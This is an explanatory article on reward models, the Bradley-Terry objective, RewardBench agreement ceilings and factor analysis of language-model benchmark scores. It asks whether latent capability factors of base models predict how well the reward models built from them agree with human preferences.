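# Latent capability factors as predictors of how well a reward model agrees with human preferences

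## What is a reward model, and what would it mean for latent factors to predict its judgement?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The higher the number, the more likely people are to prefer the answer. Developers of language models need reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and paying people to read every answer a model produces during training would cost far too much. So they collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to imitate them, and use it to grade the rest. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

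Developers almost always build a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model. Base models have scores on many capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. If those scores mostly reflect a few underlying abilities, and the same abilities determine how well a model judges answers, then a developer could use the scores to predict which base model will make the best reward model, without training any reward models. Whether this works is an open question. Stating it precisely requires concepts from machine learning and from psychometrics, the statistics of mental tests.

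### From preference pairs to a score

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the preferred response. The label usually comes from a paid annotator, though a language model can also supply it.

Developers make a reward model by replacing the base model's output layer, which predicts the next word, with a small linear layer that produces one number. In the standard design described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), this layer takes as input the model's internal state at the end of the response. The layers underneath start with whatever the base model learned about language, code or chemistry, and training usually makes only one pass through the preference data, to avoid overfitting. This starting knowledge and brief training are the main reason to expect the base model's abilities to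 affect the reward model's judgement.

The training objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r for the score that the reward model gives a response. The probability that people prefer response A to response B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

and the loss on a pair is −log P(chosen over rejected), which training tries to make small on average.

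Suppose a prompt asks at what temperature water boils on top of Everest. Response A gives about 70 °C, response B gives 100 °C, and the annotator prefers A. If the reward model scores A at 4.2 and B at 1.6, the difference is 2.6, the probability for A is 0.93, and the loss is 0.07. If the annotator had preferred B, the same scores would give a probability of 0.07 for B and a loss of 2.67. Confident mistakes therefore change the model's weights much more than confident successes do. Two equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

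The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 104.2 and 101.6 would give the same result. This means the raw scores of two reward models can't be meaningfully compared, and finding out which model is better requires counting how often each one chooses the response people preferred.

A trained reward model has two main uses, both described in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a language model so that its answers earn higher scores. In best-of-N sampling, an unchanged language model generates N answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

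### Asking a language model to judge

A cheaper method is to show an ordinary language model both responses and ask it which is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made this practice popular. Its prompt, which Lambert reproduces, instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, ignore the length and order of the responses, and finish with a verdict of A, B or tie. Such an LLM judge has had no special training for the job. A generative reward model falls between an LLM judge and a reward model that outputs a single number. It is a language model that developers have trained on preference data, but it still writes its verdict in words.

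The evidence on which kind is more accurate is mixed. Lambert's book, in its November 2026 revision, still reports that generative judges do worse than ordinary reward models on tests built for reward models. *RMGAP* (2026) found almost no difference in accuracy. A reward model with 8 billion parameters picked the right response in 69.97% of pairs, and the best prompted judge, with 235 billion, did so in 69.77%. The judge's rankings were far less stable, though, scoring 16% on the benchmark's consistency measure against 58% for the reward model. *RRC* (2026) reports that generative reward models rank responses significantly better than scalar ones trained on the same preference data, but add only marginal gains when reinforcement learning uses their output as a score. This is partly because a model that reasons before giving a verdict ends up putting nearly all its probability on one answer,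 which makes a poor graded score.

So capability could affect judgement in two ways. An LLM judge uses its abilities directly, while a reward model uses whatever abilities remain in the network after preference training. Evidence about one is therefore only weak evidence about the other.

### Counting agreement

Agreement is the share of preference pairs on which the reward model or judge picks the response labelled as preferred. A reward model picks a response by giving it the higher score, by any margin. Random guessing gives 50% agreement on average. "Faithful" judging means only agreement in this sense.

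Most of the relevant studies use the RewardBench test set (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which has 2,985 pairs in four sections.

| Section | Pairs | What makes the labelled response better |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | It is a clearly stronger answer to an open-ended request, often from a much stronger model |
| Chat Hard | 456 | It answers the actual request; many of the rejected responses read well but answer a slightly different one |
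| Safety | 740 | It refuses a dangerous or offensive request, or it answers a harmless one that merely contains alarming words |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | It is correct code or a correct mathematical solution, against one with an error |

Each section has its own accuracy score, and mathematics and code count equally within Reasoning. The original overall score also included older preference datasets at half weight, but many later studies just average the four sections.

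A person has verified each label in RewardBench, and for most pairs there is a checkable reason behind it, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Lambert and colleagues therefore hold that a good reward model should choose the verified answer every time. A large part of "agreement with human preferences" on RewardBench is the ability to notice broken code, so it would not be surprising if base models that code well became reward models that score well on it. Successors such as RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations test a different mix of abilities.

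Agreement figures are also slightly unreliable for technical reasons. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes running the same reward model on the same 985 pairs and getting 76.4%, 77.1% or 77.6%, depending only on how many pairs the computer processed at once. It concludes that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable on most results of this kind. That reward model gave the preferred responses an average score of 4.2 and the rejected ones 1.6, the same scores as in the Everest pair. A reward model can therefore score preferred responses well above rejected ones on average and still choose wrongly on almost a quarter of pairs.

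### Why people's disagreement sets a ceiling

No predictor can match every label when the labels record people's taste, because people disagree with one another. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites early agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. Better protocols reduce the disagreement but don't eliminate it. In work on *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who relabelled pairs without AI tools matched the earlier human labels on 81% of the uncontroversial pairs and 76% of the potentially controversial ones.

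People also change their own judgements over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, and chose the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They were consistent in 74% of cases where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The second figure comes from only 29 pairs, so it is not clearly different from the 50% expected by chance.

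A reward model's highest achievable agreement with human labels is usually above the rate at which humans agree with each other. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states the assumption behind most reward modelling, which is that one annotator's label is a random draw from the population. If 80% of people would prefer response A, the best possible predictor picks A and matches a random annotator 80% of the time. Two random annotators match each other only when both pick A or both pick B, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The predictor's agreement rate is twelve points higher because it always picks the majority's choice.

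Over a whole dataset, let H be the rate at which two annotators agree and c the share of people on the majority side of a given pair. The ceiling is the average of c, and 2H − 1 is the average of (2c − 1)². It follows that

H ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2H − 1)) / 2

The ceiling is at the lower end if every pair is either unanimous or an even split, and at the upper end if all pairs are equally contested. The simple noise model in *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) also gives the upper end when all annotators have the same error rate. In that model, each pair has a true label that annotators sometimes flip, so two annotators disagree exactly when only one of them has flipped it. For OpenAI's 72.6%, the ceiling is between 73% and 84%.

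Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for the older human-vote datasets at 60 to 70%. That looks somewhat pessimistic given these bounds, and several reward models on their own leaderboard averaged about 75% on a mix of such datasets. The bounds also explain a much-quoted result from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, in which GPT-4 agreed with humans on 85% of pairs while humans agreed with each other on only 81%. With H at 81%, the ceiling could be as high as 89%, so 85% is possible, and GPT-4 reached it by being good at picking the response that most people preferred.

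Those two percentages leave out ties. With ties counted, the human figure drops to 63% and GPT-4's to 60%, so an agreement figure means little unless we know how the study treated ties. Raw percentages also overstate agreement, because guessing would already be right about half the time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reanalyzed the same benchmark's human labels and found 83% agreement between people, but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Newer judges show a similar gap. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% and 73.9% of cases, but their scores on Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance and has the same endpoints, were 0.44 and 0.27.

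All of this assumes that there is a preference behind each label. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think that often there isn't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers change when they are asked again. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from their analysis of human ratings, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If changing the annotators can move the majority that easily, the ceiling on agreement for value-laden questions depends largely on who did the labelling. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is plainly better.

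Agreement also doesn't measure whether a reward model can distinguish contested pairs from clear ones, since it ignores the size of the score gap. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that the reward models it tested produced score gaps about as large on pairs that split the annotators as on pairs where the annotators agreed.

### Latent factors, on an invented example

Psychologists developed factor analysis to explain why pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others. The idea is that a few unobserved variables, the latent factors, lie behind many observed scores. For a single factor the model reads

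score of model i on benchmark j = loading of j × factor score of i + error

after rescaling every benchmark to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loading describes the benchmark and the factor score describes the model. The error holds everything about that score which the other benchmarks do not share, including plain measurement noise.

Here are five imaginary language models with percentage scores on four imaginary benchmarks.

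| Model | Maths | Coding | Knowledge | Refusing harmful requests | Factor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 37 | 65 | 84 | −1.13 |
| B | 40 | 29 | 60 | 76 | −1.03 |
| C | 50 | 53 | 70 | 72 | 0.11 |
| D | 60 | 45 | 80 | 80 | 0.72 |
| E | 70 | 61 | 75 | 88 | 1.33 |
| *Loading* | *0.94* | *0.84* | *0.84* | *0.34* | |

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between benchmarks. Maths correlates at 0.8 with both coding and knowledge, coding correlates at 0.7 with knowledge, and refusal correlates at only 0.3 with each of the others. The analysis then looks for loadings whose products reproduce these correlations. The loadings in the bottom row reproduce them quite well. For example, 0.94 × 0.84 gives 0.79 for maths and coding, and 0.94 × 0.34 gives 0.32 for maths and refusal. All four loadings are positive, so psychometricians would call this a general factor, though refusal loads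 only weakly on it. Squaring a benchmark's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor explains, which is 89% for maths and 12% for refusal.

The factor scores come from weighting each model's results, with the most weight on the benchmarks that have the least error. Model A has the second-best refusal score in the table and still ends up last, because refusal counts for almost nothing. (Nobody should run a factor analysis on five models in earnest. Item response theory applies a related idea to single test questions instead of whole benchmarks.)

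Many studies of AI benchmarks use principal component analysis (PCA) instead. PCA finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most total variance, and it has no error term. On the invented table, the first component has loadings of 0.93, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.48. The loading for refusal is higher than in the factor analysis (0.48 rather than 0.34) because PCA tries to capture the variance specific to refusal, which factor analysis treats as error. The component accounts for 67% of the total variance and the factor for 61%, but the component reproduces the correlations less accurately. It implies a correlation of 0.45 between maths and refusal, when the actual figure is 0.3.

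Costello and Osborne call PCA "not a true method of factor analysis", but note that statisticians disagree about when to use it. Schreiber, in *Issues and recommendations for exploratory factor analysis and principal component analysis*, recommends factor analysis whenever the aim is to identify latent factors. The two methods often give similar results when there are dozens of strongly correlated benchmarks, but PCA can make a shared ability look broader than it is when there are only a handful of noisy ones.

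Neither method produces names for the factors, so a label such as "reasoning factor" is the researcher's interpretation of a pattern of loadings. With two or more factors, the researcher can also rotate them, which changes the loadings but not how well the factors fit the data.

### What has to hold for the prediction to work

Now suppose that somebody turns each of the five imaginary models into a reward model, using the same preference data, and that the results agree with human labels on 68, 74, 73, 79 and 81% of pairs, in order from A to E. Fitting a straight line to these figures gives

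predicted agreement = 75 + 4.2 × factor score

Latent factors predict a reward model's judgement if a line like this also holds for models that were not used to fit it. That depends on three linked claims.

The benchmarks must first share factors. If maths, coding and knowledge scores were uncorrelated across models, there would be no factor score to put into the equation, and a developer would have to consult each benchmark separately. Shared factors are not quite enough, since scores could rise together merely because bigger and newer models do better at everything.

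Factors that describe how well a model answers questions must also predict how well it judges answers. Solving a problem and recognising the better of two solutions are different tasks, and a preference for a warmer or shorter reply may have little to do with either. The slope of 4.2 in the example represents the assumed relationship between the factor and judging. A slope near zero would mean that the factor, though real, doesn't help predict how well the reward model agrees with human preferences.

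The factor score must also predict agreement closely enough to be useful for a particular model. In the example, the correlation between the two is 0.88, which most people would call strong. Yet the line predicts 70.7% agreement for model B, whose true figure is 74%, and it ranks C above B even though B is better, so a developer using it to choose between them would pick the wrong one. Errors of two or three points are no larger than the technical noise that Interconnects describes, but they can be as large as the whole difference between two candidates.

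No published study seems to have estimated latent factors from a set of capability benchmarks and then regressed reward-model agreement on the factor scores. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) come closest in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They trained reward models from 40 chat models, measured each on RewardBench, and compared the results with scores on 33 benchmarks that they describe as proxies for latent skills. But they used the benchmark scores directly and did not extract factors, so the evidence for or against latent factors as predictors has to come from separate studies of the individual steps, mostly on different sets of models.

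## Do capability benchmarks share latent factors?

Capability benchmarks do share latent factors, at least in the sets of scores that researchers have analysed so far. Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and a single factor or component usually accounts for 50% to 90% of the differences among models. The number of further factors is less clear. Researchers have reported totals from one to eight, and much of that variation comes from their own choices in the analysis.

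### From a table of scores to a few factors

An analysis starts with a score matrix, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Real matrices have missing scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks and could fill only 23.3% of the cells. An analyst can drop the incomplete rows and columns, which may leave very few models, or fill the gaps with estimates from similar models, which can make the matrix look more orderly than it is.

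The next step is to compute the correlation between every pair of benchmarks. A common check is the Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin (KMO) measure, which compares these correlations with the partial correlations, the ones that remain between each pair after controlling for all the other benchmarks. A value near 1 means the partial correlations are relatively small, so the benchmarks share variance as a group and factor analysis makes sense.

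The analyst then has to decide how many factors to keep. The correlations yield a list of components, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much variance it captures, where one benchmark's variance counts as 1. For the invented table of five models and four benchmarks, the eigenvalues are 2.69, 0.84, 0.30 and 0.17. They add up to 4, so the first component captures 67% of the variance. A rule of thumb called Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component captures more variance than a single benchmark does. But random numbers also produce eigenvalues above 1. In a table of pure noise with 60 models and 44 benchmarks, about 18 of the 44 components would pass.

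Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, corrects for this. The analyst generates a table of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real data, computes its eigenvalues, and repeats this several hundred times. The analyst keeps the first real component if its eigenvalue exceeds the first eigenvalue of nearly all the random tables, keeps the second if its eigenvalue exceeds nearly all the second eigenvalues, and so on until a component fails. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a typical version, with 500 random tables and the 95th percentile as the threshold.

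How large a correlation must be to suggest a shared factor depends on the number of models. With n models, two unrelated columns of random numbers typically correlate at about ±1/√(n − 1), which is ±0.5 for five models and ±0.04 for 591. The correlations of 0.7 and 0.8 across five models in the invented table could easily be due to chance.

Once the number of factors is fixed, the analyst estimates the loadings. Several of the studies below use principal axis factoring, which looks for loadings that satisfy

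R ≈ ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

Here R is the correlation matrix, and Λ contains the loadings, with one row per benchmark and one column per factor. Ψ contains the variance in each benchmark that the factors don't explain.

If there are two or more factors, the analyst also has to choose a rotation. Suppose that every reasoning test loads 0.8 on one factor and 0.4 on another, while every reading test loads 0.8 and −0.4. This looks like a general factor, explaining 64% of the variance, plus a minor contrast between the two kinds of test, explaining 16%. If the analyst rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the reasoning tests load 0.85 and 0.28 and the reading tests 0.28 and 0.85, which looks like two separate abilities, each explaining 40% of the variance. Both versions imply the same correlations, 0.8 between tests of the same kind and 0.48 between tests of different kinds.

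Varimax, the most common rotation, keeps the factors uncorrelated and tends to produce solutions like the second one, in which each test loads heavily on few factors. Oblique rotations such as oblimin allow the factors to correlate. In this example, an oblique solution could give each kind of test its own factor, with loadings of 0.89 and a correlation of 0.6 between the two factors. The data may therefore contain a strong general factor even when a study reports several factors after rotation.

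Finally, the analyst names each factor after the tests that load most on it and computes each model's factor scores. A standard formula is ΛᵀR⁻¹p, where Λ is the matrix of loadings, R is the correlation matrix of the benchmarks, and p is a model's list of rescaled benchmark scores. A developer who had the loadings could use this formula to score a new base model without repeating the analysis.

### The first studies

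Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models from the GPT-3 era on 27 tasks from HELM, a public evaluation suite. The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, and got three. After an oblique rotation, they named these comprehension, language modelling (next-word prediction) and reasoning. The three factors together explained 82% of the variance.

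The sample was small for such an analysis, and the factor model fit poorly. Its CFI, a standard index of fit, was 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which is more reliable with small samples, gave nearly the same grouping of tasks. But the reasoning factor depends heavily on two language models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT had reasoning scores of 3.58 and 3.11, and the next best model had 1.04, so the reasoning tasks correlate largely because the same two models were far ahead on them. The factors also correlated with one another (0.51 for comprehension and reasoning), which is consistent with a general factor above them.

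A year later, Ilić and Gignac studied far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, which left 591. Their 12 tests covered school mathematics, commonsense reasoning, reading and factual knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, and KMO was 0.93. The mean correlation was 0.73, compared with only about 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on different cognitive tests.

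Ilić and Gignac expected four group factors below a general one, but that model produced impossible negative variances. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model also fitted poorly. They settled on a general factor plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading, and the fit became acceptable only after they allowed three pairs of very similar tests to share additional variance. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. (Zeng and Papailiopoulos quote 85% for this study, which is not its published result.) Because Ilić and Gignac adjusted their model several times on the same data, the strong general factor is more trustworthy than the model's finer structure.

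Neither study tried to predict anything with its factors. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did. They applied PCA to 77 base models on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. They read the first as general capability, the second as reasoning, with an emphasis on mathematics and code, and the third as programming. Their method consists of three equations:

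B_im ≈ γ_i · S_m

S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

E_m ≈ h σ(β · S_m + α), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

In the first equation, B_im is the error of model m on ordinary benchmark i, S_m is the model's short list of component scores, and the benchmark's weights γ_i connect the two. The second equation relates the component scores to C_m, the compute used to train the model, with a separate slope and intercept for each model family f. The third predicts E_m, the model's error on a new task. The weights β give the importance of each component for that task, α sets the task's difficulty, and h, between 0.8 and 1, accounts for the error rate of models that are only guessing.

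The function σ is the logistic link, the S-shaped curve that also turns score differences into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. It keeps predicted errors between 0 and 1, and it makes equal gains in capability reduce the error more in the middle of the range. With h at 1, lowering the quantity in brackets from 0 to −1 cuts the error from 50% to 27%, while lowering it from −3 to −4 cuts the error only from 4.7% to 1.8%.

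Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the third equation on the 47 models that had used the least computing power and tested it on the 30 that had used more. The component scores predicted the stronger models' results on tasks such as unscrambling words much better than computing power did. They also registered their predictions in advance, and these held up well on 20 models released later. The equations accurately predicted GPT-4's score on two agent benchmarks from weaker models, but this is weaker evidence because each benchmark had only one or two held-out models.

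Ruan and colleagues' method is the closest existing template for predicting how well a reward model agrees with human preferences. E_m would be twice the share of preference pairs that the reward model gets wrong, so that random guessing gives an error of 1, and S_m would be the component scores of its base model. Ruan and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic, language puzzles and agent tasks, but not on reward models.

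### More recent collections

The next attempt, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), covered many more kinds of test. It ran 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks, from sentiment classification to legal reasoning, and extracted eight factors by principal axis factoring. Its labels for the factors include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge, and social and ethical judgement. The structure was stable in one respect, since all eight factors reappeared, rotated by less than 14 degrees, when the researchers left out a random 30% of the models.

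The number of factors, eight, is less certain. Maimon and colleagues chose it using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, but neither criterion compares the factors with noise. Some of the eight factors are also weak. No task loads above 0.38 on the social and ethical factor, so that factor accounts for at most about 14% of any task's variance.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, got a much simpler result from 156 models and ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explains 75% of the variance. Its loadings were 0.94 for graduate-level science questions, 0.93 for competitive programming, 0.86 for following instructions and 0.83 for working in a command line, and the lowest was 0.77. This is the cleanest evidence of a general factor in current models, because the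 sample is large and parallel analysis is a sound way to decide how many factors to keep. But Haznitrama and colleagues chose benchmarks that the field accepts as standard measures of model intelligence, which makes the benchmarks more likely to correlate.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a more varied set of benchmarks that included computer use, games and video. The first principal component captured about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. A second component was borderline in a parallel analysis, which compares components with those found in random data. Models that scored high on the second component were good at agent tasks and poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

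Epoch AI has also published the rank correlations between benchmarks, which have a median of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so sharing a category makes fairly little difference. Epoch AI warns that some of these correlations are based on very few models tested on both benchmarks.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead estimated the number of factors by hiding some of the known scores in their matrix and predicting them with different numbers of components. Two components gave the smallest error. The first had the same sign on all 133 benchmarks and ranked models roughly by overall strength. The second separated coding and long-document benchmarks from those for web search and competition mathematics. Their final method, which builds on this, predicted hidden scores with a typical error of 4.6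 points.

| Study | Models | Tests | How the analysts chose the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three correlated factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then model fit | General factor, 65.6%, plus knowledge and reading |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Variance covered and accuracy of predictions | Three components, the first nearly 80% |
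| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | Eight factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor, 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Released since 2023 | Parallel analysis | One component, about 50%, and a borderline second |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | Error on hidden scores | Two components |

### Why the number of factors varies

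The choice of tests probably matters most, because a battery of similar tests will almost inevitably produce one large factor. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), the first component explains 95% of the variance across 23 cybersecurity tasks. Nine of the 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's study came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and its three knowledge composites correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this kind of overlap may have inflated their general factor.

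An ability also can't show up as a factor unless several tests measure it. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because their battery contained four tests of next-word prediction and related grammar. Most later batteries contain few or no such tests, and the factor doesn't appear in their results. A narrow battery can therefore miss abilities. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on a picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic human intelligence test, had almost no correlation (0.09) with models' average scores on standard benchmarks, although this correlation is based on only ten models.

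The choice of models has a similar effect. A sample that runs from GPT-2 to the latest systems will show high correlations because newer models do better at nearly everything. Individual strengths and weaknesses are easier to see among models of similar overall ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component of four well-known benchmarks explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained for extended reasoning arrived. Reasoning models are a plausible explanation for the drop, but the later group contains only four models. Random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component of roughly that size, and Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

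Factor analysis also assumes linear relationships, which percentage scores often violate. Half of Ilić and Gignac's models scored above 82% on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, while half scored below 9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As weak models improve, they gain first on HellaSwag and only later on GSM8K, so the relationship between the two scores is curved. Factor analysis may need an extra factor to fit that curve, and the extra factor would separate easy tests from hard ones. HellaSwag correlates at 0.95 with another test on which most of these models scored well, but at only 0.58 with GSM8K. Part of that gap may be due to difficulty rather than subject.

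A common remedy is the logit transformation, log(s / (100 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100, so a rise from 90 to 95% counts nearly four times as much as a rise from 50 to 55%. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, two components predicted hidden scores best with or without the transformation.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) argues that the number of additional factors depends as much on the stopping rule as on the data. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, yet parallel analysis allows up to three. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the same method on another set of leaderboard scores and keeps five. Rules based on explained variance are no more consistent. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) needs two, six or eight components to explain 90%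 of the variance, depending on the score matrix.

These results don't really conflict. Parallel analysis tests whether a factor is bigger than chance would produce, and with enough data a factor can pass that test and still be too small to matter. Someone who wants to predict reward models needs to know how many factors improve predictions for models outside the sample, so the approaches of Zeng and Papailiopoulos and of Ruan and colleagues are more relevant. Zeng and Papailiopoulos find two factors and Ruan and colleagues find three, and in both cases the first component explains most of the variance.

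### No study included a test of judging

None of these batteries appears to include a task that scores a model on whether it picks the one of two answers that people prefer. The general factor therefore summarises how well models answer questions, write code and use tools, and these analyses could not have detected a separate ability to judge answers.

Some studies do include human preferences, but as votes on the models' own answers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix has a column for ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for one of two anonymous answers. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.70 across 69 models between a single capability scale and the ranking on the same site, now called LMArena. People evidently tend to prefer the answers of more capable models, but this doesn't show that those models can predict which answers people will prefer.

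Maimon and colleagues made a similar comparison for the 13 models they shared with Chatbot Arena. The average of their eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the site's ratings, while an average based on PCA reached only 0.28, which they count in favour of factor analysis. But the plain average of all the task scores reached about 0.86, and a single question-answering task reached 0.97. These differences are uncertain with only 13 models, and choosing the best of 44 tasks after the fact inflates that task's correlation. Because extracting factors did not visibly improve on averaging the scores, anyone who uses factors to predict reward models should compare them with the plain average too.

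A few ordinary benchmarks are closer to judging tasks. In CivilComments, a model judges whether people would find an online comment toxic. Burnell and colleagues found that it loads at 0.83 on their reasoning factor, but Maimon and colleagues place it on their weak social and ethical factor, with a loading of 0.38. TruthfulQA tests whether a model chooses the truth over a popular misconception. Burnell and colleagues found that it also loads on their reasoning factor. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), a three-factor analysis of individual questions from six benchmarks, found that it loads most strongly on a factor of its own.

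## Is the general factor an ability, or a trace of model size, date and developer?

The general factor could be a single ability that helps with every test. But it might just reflect a model's size, release date and developer, because larger models, newer models and models from well-funded developers tend to do better at nearly everything.

These explanations overlap because developers make models more able partly by making them bigger. An analyst who removes every difference associated with size will therefore remove some real ability too. Someone choosing a base model can more usefully ask whether models of the same size and age still differ on the general factor, and whether those differences predict anything.

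### Model size

Ryan Kearns tested the objection in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that stopped taking entries in March 2025. The models ranged from under 1 billion to more than 140 billion parameters. The tests were 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were once difficult for language models, such as detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of shuffled objects.

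The average rank correlation between pairs of subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to each subtask's scores against the logarithm of parameter count, and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, out of a possible 19. Size therefore explains some of the shared variation, but most of it remains. The correction is probably incomplete, because parameter count doesn't reflect the amount of training text, which also affects performance.

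Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is an illusion created by scale. The argument rests on a comparison of factor models, each with five factors. An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, with 72% of the common variance (the variance that the factors explain between them) and the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes two changes. It lets size influence each factor directly:

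factor score of model i = w × log(parameters of model i) + residual

It also replaces each subtask score B with a logistic transformation, log((B − c) / (1 − B)), where c is the score expected from guessing. In this model, the dominant factor splits into three sizeable ones.

| Logistic transformation | Size in the model | Shares of common variance, largest factors | Variance in those factors' scores that size explains |
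|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72%, 16% | 47%, 42% |
| Yes | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 53%, 37%, 39% |
| Yes | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 38%, 55%, 42% |

The second row undermines the conclusion. The transformation alone splits the dominant factor in almost exactly the same way, so the split doesn't come from controlling for size. Kearns doesn't report the shares for a model that includes size without the transformation, which would be the direct test. Size also explains 55% of the variance in one of the structured model's factors, more than it explained in the original dominant factor.

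The transformation may split the factor partly because it magnifies noise. On a subtask with two options, guessing scores 50% on average. A rise from 51% to 52% moves the transformed score by 0.71, while a rise from 75% to 76% moves it by only 0.08. Most subtasks have 250 questions, so chance alone can easily shift a guessing model's score by three points. Kearns's factor model also allows the three factors to correlate, and they probably do, since all three rise with model size. A general factor could therefore still underlie all three.

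Adding model size improved two standard criteria that weigh a statistical model's fit against its complexity. This shows that size helps predict the scores, which few people dispute, but the factor could still reflect more than size.

Prediction is a better test of that. Kearns hid one subtask at a time and estimated every model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the hidden subtask to learn how those abilities related to scores on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The mean squared error, on the transformed scale, was 1.156 for the structured model and 1.473 for PCA. That difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and 70% of it comes from one subtask, on working out the timing of events.

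Predicting from model size alone gave an error of 3.561 and did worse than PCA on all 19 subtasks. If the first few components reflected only size, PCA could not have beaten it so consistently. The subtasks all come from one benchmark and are multiple-choice, so some of PCA's advantage may come from capturing skill at that format.

### Release date

Krakauer looked at release date instead, with far less data. The main analysis used five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. Only 19 of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 had scores on all five. The first component explained 90% of the variance. To remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysed the residuals, which show whether a model is better or worse than expected for its date. Release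 date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive after this adjustment, and the first component still explained 77% of the remaining variance.

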